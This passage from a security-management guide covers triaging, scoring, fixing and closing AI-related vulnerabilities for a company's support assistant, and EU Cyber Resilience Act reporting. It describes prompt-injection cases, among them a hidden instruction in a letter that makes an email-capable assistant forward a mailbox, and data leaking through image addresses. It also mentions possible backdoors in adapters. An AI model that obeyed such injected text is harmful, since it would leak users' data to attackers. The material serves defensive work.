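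Not every alarm deserves a number. With the base rate above, numbering each one would bury 95 real findings under 999 false ones. The rule can depend on the test:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scanner alarm | Quarantine the file and log the alarm. Assign a number if a reviewer confirms it or can't explain it. |
| Missing or failed scan | Keep the file out until a scan succeeds. No number. |
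| Failed signature or hash | Download the files again. Assign a number if verification still fails. |
| Possible backdoor | Assign a number if the behaviour can be reproduced, or if a reviewer can't explain the difference from the base model. |
| Successful injection with a harmful effect | Assign a number after one success, and record the rate. |
| Failed permission check or leaked test document | Assign a number at once. |

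The CVE Program's rule of one identifier for each flaw that a supplier could fix on its own also works inside a company. Suppose that in the injection test the assistant shows A one of B's orders in 6 of 20 attempts, and that the permission check fails as expected. Restricting the tool would fix both, so they are one finding:

```yaml
finding:
  id: ACO-2026-0014
  aliases: []
  asset: get_order tool
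  flaw: returns any customer's order, whoever asks
  found: 2026-12-03
  tests:
    permission-check: failed, 1 of 1
    injection-test: order shown in chat, 6 of 20
  tested-with:
    prompt: prompt-support-main, version 47
    model: example-lab/base-8b, commit 4f1c9a7e
  deployments: [main server, smaller server]
  evidence: test log of 2026-12-03
  owner: machine-learning team
  reported-to: nobody outside, the tool is the company's own
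  status: open
```

The finding names the tool as the asset because the tool needs the fix. For a flaw in a downloaded model, the entry would identify the model the same way a VEX statement does, and the company could use its lineage search to fill in the deployments. The company should also report the flaw to the model's publisher. If the flaw later gets a CVE or another public identifier, that identifier goes under `aliases`.

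## Setting priorities, fixing and closing findings

The finding about the order tool has an owner and an open status, but no deadline. The company still has to decide whether to make that repair before upgrading PyTorch, and how to tell when each job is finished. Most teams start with severity scores, which have to be used carefully when a flaw involves a model.

### One prompt injection, two scores

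Suppose an attacker sends a letter containing a hidden instruction, worded to get past an injection filter, and an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise it. At one company the assistant can only answer, so the worst result is a summary that is misleading or includes a line from an internal document. At another company the same model can also read the employee's mailbox and send email, and the instruction makes it forward the mailbox to the attacker and write to colleagues in the employee's name.

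An assessor using version 4.0 of CVSS would answer most questions identically for both:

| Question | Assistant that only answers | Assistant that can send email |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker works from | The network | The network |
| Complexity | High, because of the filter | High, because of the filter |
| Account needed | None | None |
| User's part in the attack | Active | Active |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
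| Loss of integrity | Low | High |
| Loss of availability, harm to other systems | None | None |
| Score | 2.1, "Low" | 7.4, "High" |

The scores come from OWASP, whose draft scoring system for AI agents includes worked examples with exactly these two sets of answers.

The model and the letter are the same in both companies, so the scores differ only because of what the assistant is allowed to do. The model's publisher could not have chosen between 2.1 and 7.4, because it doesn't know which tools a customer will connect. CVSS allows for this by letting customers replace a supplier's answers with their own, and for AI flaws they nearly always should. Assessors can still disagree, since one who regarded the mailbox as a separate system would enter the harm under "other systems" and get a different score.

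CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works. Version 4.0 records whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which covers attacks that need several attempts, but only as a yes or no. An injection that works nine times in ten can therefore get the same score as one that works once in a thousand.

### OWASP's uplift for agents

OWASP's proposal, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the AI system can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and variability, and adds them up to get *F*. Then:

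- uplift = (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 without effective safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones.

The assistant that only answers questions might get one point for variability and half a point each for language, context, incomplete logs and memory within a session, so *F* = 3. The email-sending assistant acts without approval, has a limited tool and takes instructions in plain language, which raises *F* to 5.

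- only answers: 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.3 × 0.97 ≈ 4.4, "Medium"
- can send email: 7.4 + 2.6 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 8.7, "High"

The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks. OWASP's example for the 2.1 flaw, a long-running assistant that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers, has *F* = 6.5 and a final score of 7.1, or "High". The 6.5 includes a full point for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But under OWASP's scoring guide, a full point is only for systems that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Systems that can only update their own prompts get half a point. Half a point here would lower the final score to 6.7, or "Medium", so the severity band depends on one debatable judgement.

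The uplift also bunches scores near the top of the scale. CVSS rates OWASP's ten examples from "Low" to "Critical", while AIVSS rates seven "Critical" and three "High". This is partly because OWASP chose serious examples and assumed no safeguards, but a team with forty findings needs a method that gives some of them lower priority.

OWASP's advice on interpreting the result is more useful than the number itself. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, most of the danger comes from the deployment, and the team should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy before it works on the underlying flaw.

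### Decision trees and evidence of attacks

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. For organisations that run software, the decision depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attack can be automated, and how badly it would affect safety and the organisation's work. Each path ends in an action: defer, schedule, fix outside the normal cycle, or fix immediately. OWASP is drafting a version for AI agents to complement AIVSS.

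SSVC suits AI findings because its questions have answers even when nobody has issued a CVE. It also lets an organisation adapt the tree, and the appliance company could use a short one, taking the first row that fits:

| Situation | Priority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw and can reach it here, or a test has exposed customers' data or moved money | Immediate | Contain within a day, fix within 14 days |
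| An outsider could run code or reach data, but nobody has shown it happening here | Out of cycle | 30 days |
| An attack would need another safeguard to fail first, or would cause only a wrong answer or an interruption | Scheduled | 90 days, or earlier if an outside date requires it |
| None of these | Deferred | Review in six months |

The third row has a weakness because flaws can become more serious in combination, as Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out at the CVE Program's July forum. Whoever schedules a finding because another safeguard protects against it should link the finding's record to the safeguard's, so that a failure in the safeguard raises the priority of both.

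The best public evidence for the first row is the KEV catalog. Besides LiteLLM and Starlette, it also includes Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications. All three are conventional programs used around a model. CISA added Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March 2026, according to Expel, a security monitoring company.

Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs, or about 50. This is a vendor's figure based on a broad definition of evidence, which includes published demonstrations and changes in EPSS scores (estimates of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days) as well as real attacks. The share that attackers have actually used is probably lower. The categories are also loose, since one of the three CVEs listed under LiteLLM is for malicious code in the scanner Trivy.

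Still, the figure supports fixing a small group of library flaws first. It can't help rank the order tool, because nobody outside the company knows the tool exists. For such findings, the company's own successful test is the only evidence, and a lack of reported attacks is no reason to wait.

Scanners may miss even the most important flaws. Expel checked whether Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published tests for the leading CVEs in each product. They had tests for all of the Langflow CVEs but only 22 per cent of those in Hugging Face's software. Expel counted only one group of Tenable's tests, so actual coverage may be higher.

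Flaws that are quick to fix don't need ranking. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. About 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from reviewers. A library upgrade that takes an hour can go ahead without that argument, but replacing a base model can take weeks, so it is worth finding out first whether the flaw matters.

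### Remedies and what they cost

| Asset | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | Upgrade and restart | Hours, or days if other packages have to change too |
| Pickle file | Convert to safetensors on an isolated machine | Under an hour for an adapter |
| Base model | Replace or retrain | Weeks of retesting, plus new adapters and quantised copies |
| Adapter | Retrain on cleaned data or on the new base | Preparing the data, more than computing |
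| System prompt | Restrict the tools behind it | Tasks go back to staff |
| Vector store | Remove documents, or rebuild from trusted sources | Reviewing the sources |
| Hosted model | Change the version or the provider | Retesting, new settings, possibly a higher price |

A loader upgrade is less routine than the Starlette one. Each vLLM release requires a particular version of PyTorch, so the company has to upgrade both together and then check that the models still load and respond normally.

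Conversion to safetensors would not remove a backdoor from the German adapter's weights.

Replacing the base model is the remedy that takes the most work, because the company would also have to replace both adapters. It can retrain its own adapter because it has the data. It has no data for the German one, so it would have to wait for the author to update it, train a replacement, or send German questions to the hosted model. It would also need a new 4-bit copy and have to retest the prompt with every combination. If a flaw matters only when the model has a certain tool, removing the tool takes much less work.

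For a vector store, deleting the harmful documents is enough if the manifest identifies everything that arrived by the same route. Otherwise the company has to rebuild the store. Recomputing the vectors for 40,000 documents takes one night, but reviewing them all at two minutes each would take one person about 1,330 hours. If the manifest narrows the search to 1,500 tickets from one month's imports, the review takes 50 hours. Backups need the same cleanup, because restoring an old one would bring the planted text back.

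### Mitigated is not closed

A filter that looks for injected instructions is a mitigation. It makes an attack less likely to work, but the assistant can still do the harm whenever the filter misses something, as Microsoft's filter did in EchoLeak. Even if the filter blocked every attack in the test, the finding should stay open, with "mitigated" as its status and a date for review. Under OWASP's standard, a safeguard is strong if the team has tested it under realistic conditions, can enforce it consistently, and has made it fail closed where possible. A filter that lets messages through whenever it is overloaded doesn't meet that standard.

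Reducing a permission can close a finding if software outside the model enforces the limit, as the repaired order tool would. Because the finding concerned the orders, it can be closed even if the model follows injected instructions as readily as before.

The team has to check that removing the permission blocks every route to the harm. Suppose the second company stops its assistant from sending email. The attacker can no longer have the mailbox forwarded, but if the assistant can still display images from any website, it can put the same data in an image's address. It is therefore better to record the finding as "mailbox contents can reach an outsider", which would remain open, than as "the assistant can send email", which would be closed. The finding also stays open for any deployment that still has the permission.

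An organisation that can't afford to fix a flaw may legitimately accept it if a named manager makes the decision and the decision expires, for instance after six months. The register should list the flaw as an accepted risk rather than as fixed.

### Closing a flaw that appears only sometimes

The 3/*n* limit for a clean test suite can also serve as a closing test. It comes from the chance of 300 clean attempts in a row, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ if the true failure rate is *p*. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

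- (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

One success in the 300 attempts raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on traffic, because 2,000 relevant conversations a week could produce up to 20 failures. It also depends on how often the flaw worked before the repair, because one that worked once in a hundred attempts has a 5 per cent chance of passing this test unrepaired. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

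The attempts have to be independent. Running one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt, and at temperature zero the runs may amount to little more than one attempt. Trying 30 wordings ten times each is better, but even if all of them fail, nearly 10 per cent of other wordings might still work, because the sample contains only 30 wordings.

The inference doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for inputs that don't. A filter could stop all 300 English test prompts and then miss one of them translated into Polish. Each failed attempt also gives the attacker information, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Even an attacker who learned nothing, with a fixed 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at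 least once in 500 attempts.

A statistical test can close a finding about accidental failures, such as an adapter that repeats private details to customers who ask ordinary questions. For a flaw that someone would exploit deliberately, the company should restrict access with permissions or remove the data. It should also have a tester who knows about the repair spend a fixed time, say two days, trying to get round it. A failed attempt is worth recording, but it doesn't set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success.

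Changing a model to fix one problem can cause another. An adapter retrained to withhold phone numbers might refuse to give customers the company's own helpline number. The test used to close each finding should stay in a suite that also includes ordinary questions and runs after every change to a model, prompt or adapter.

Small regressions are hard to tell from chance. Suppose the old and new models answer the same 500 questions. The new one gets 25 wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 15 per cent of the time. Someone should still read the 25 new errors, because one wrong instruction about a gas hob matters more than the total number of errors.

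### A register for the support assistant

The company's register on 4 December 2026 might contain these six findings. The test results are invented. Finding numbers are shortened from their full form, such as `ACO-2026-0014`.

| No. | Finding | Owner | Priority and deadline | Remedy | Closing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0014 | Order tool returns any customer's orders | Machine-learning team | Immediate: contain by 4 December, fix by 17 December | Tool checks whose session it is | Direct calls for another customer's orders fail on both servers |
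| 0015 | PyTorch 2.8.0 has CVE-2026-24747, and the main server loads a stranger's pickle file | Machine-learning team | Out of cycle: 3 January | Upgrade PyTorch and vLLM; convert the German adapter | Running process reports 2.10.0 or later; server rejects a harmless pickle file |
| 0016 | In-house adapter repeats real customers' phone numbers, in 12 of 200 ordinary questions | Machine-learning team | Immediate: contain by 5 December, fix by 18 December | Remove personal details from the training data and retrain | Search of the training file finds none; no numbers in 300 varied questions |
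| 0017 | Customers' tickets enter the vector store unreviewed, and only the search filter keeps them apart | Support documentation team | Scheduled: 4 March | Database enforces the customer rule as well | With the application's filter off in a test copy, B's search does not return A's ticket |
| 0018 | 4-bit copy comes from an unknown volunteer, and nobody has tested it with the prompt | Machine-learning team | Out of cycle: 3 January | Make a 4-bit copy from the company's own base model | Deployed hash matches the new file; full suite passes |
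| 0019 | Hosted model retires on 22 January, and its replacement rejects the current settings | Machine-learning team | Scheduled: 15 January | Change the settings and move to the replacement | Full suite passes; logs show no calls to the old model |

Only 0015 has a CVE. A register that a scanner filled in automatically would contain that finding and miss the two immediate ones.

The company can contain 0014 by switching off the order tool, though customers would then have to ask a person about their orders for a few days. It can contain 0016 by switching off the adapter, though answers would then sound less like its own staff. It can instead mask phone numbers in the output, but masking is a filter, so it would give the company more time to fix 0016 and leave the finding open.

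One team owns five of the six findings and has four deadlines within about a month over Christmas, which is a reason to move work or people now. If the team has to delay a fix, delaying 0018 is better than delaying 0015, because the company can turn off the smaller server and accept slower answers at busy times.

### Measuring whether the programme works

The number of open findings is a poor measure, because it rises when a team starts looking harder. Jerry Gamblin argued at the CVE forum for measuring exploitation and remediation outcomes instead. For AI assets, five measures would cover most of what can go wrong:

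| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Share of deployed models with an exact commit, file hashes and known parents | Compare the inventory with a fresh disk scan |
| Time to answer "are we affected?" | Hold a drill each quarter with an invented advisory about one model in use |
| Share of findings past their deadline, by priority | The register |
| Share of closed findings that fail their closing test again within six months | The regression suite |
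| Share of planted test items that the checks catch | Submit a harmless pickle file and a marked document without warning the team |

The drill is probably the most informative, because it tests the inventory, the lineage records and the list of owners at once. The time to answer should include tracking down any "unknown" results.

Average time to close a finding is a popular measure, but it is misleading because it leaves out findings that are still open. If a team closes nine easy findings in five days each and leaves a tenth open for a year, the average is still five days. The share of findings still open 30 days after discovery includes the tenth. Teams can lower that share by marking findings as closed when they have only been mitigated, so each quarter someone outside the team should repeat a few of the tests used to close findings.

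### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Some deadlines come from the law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates the security of hardware and software products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Jones Day (2026) notes that this includes products already on the market. The text on EUR-Lex sets these deadlines:

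| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

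The manufacturer reports once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to both ENISA and a national response team. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the national team can delay passing the report on to other countries in exceptional cases, which may reassure a manufacturer whose flaw has no fix yet. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

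The act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software they only access remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance of 27 July. The guidance is not binding, but on this reading the support assistant is outside the act as long as it is only a service on the company's website.

That would change if the company sold a connected oven with the assistant built into its app. The act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. The company's servers would then count as part of the oven. The hosted Claude model is a harder case, because Anthropic designed it independently.

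The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. The reporting duty is narrower, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A planted ticket that sent an oven owner's data to a stranger would meet that condition, but the company's own tests wouldn't, nor would a customer jailbreaking a model on their own laptop. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, points out that a flaw in someone else's component also counts if attackers can exploit it in the manufacturer's product. The oven's maker could therefore have to report an attack through PyTorch.

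A filter is a mitigating measure, so putting one in place starts the 14-day legal deadline for the final report, even though the finding should stay open in the company's register.

The first reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission takes to mean that an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. That moment is hard to identify for a model that misbehaves only sometimes. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform did not record the moment of awareness when it opened, so manufacturers needed their own evidence. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page announces an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November and warns that the documentation is not yet up to date, so a company should check the current form before it has to file a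 report. Whether or not the platform now records awareness, the register should show when someone first suspected an attack and when the team confirmed it.

A service outside the CRA can have other duties. If the order tool showed real customers each other's orders, that may be a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company would then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The test behind 0014 used invented customers, but the company should search its logs the same day for real cases.

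From December 2027 the CRA will also affect how manufacturers test and repair AI products. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests at intervals will not be enough, and that manufacturers will have to review whether new threats require new tests. Rerunning a fixed set of 300 injection prompts would therefore be insufficient. An update that significantly changes a product's security risk may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Manufacturers don't have to retest aspects that the change doesn't affect, but after a change of model it will be hard to show which behaviours are unaffected.

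A product that is also a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act will count as meeting that Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the CRA's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this. The Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws interact.

Manufacturers will normally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. A manufacturer that builds a model into an oven should expect to replace the model several times during the support period, and to pay for retesting each time, because providers give little notice before retiring models and publishers seldom repair open weights.
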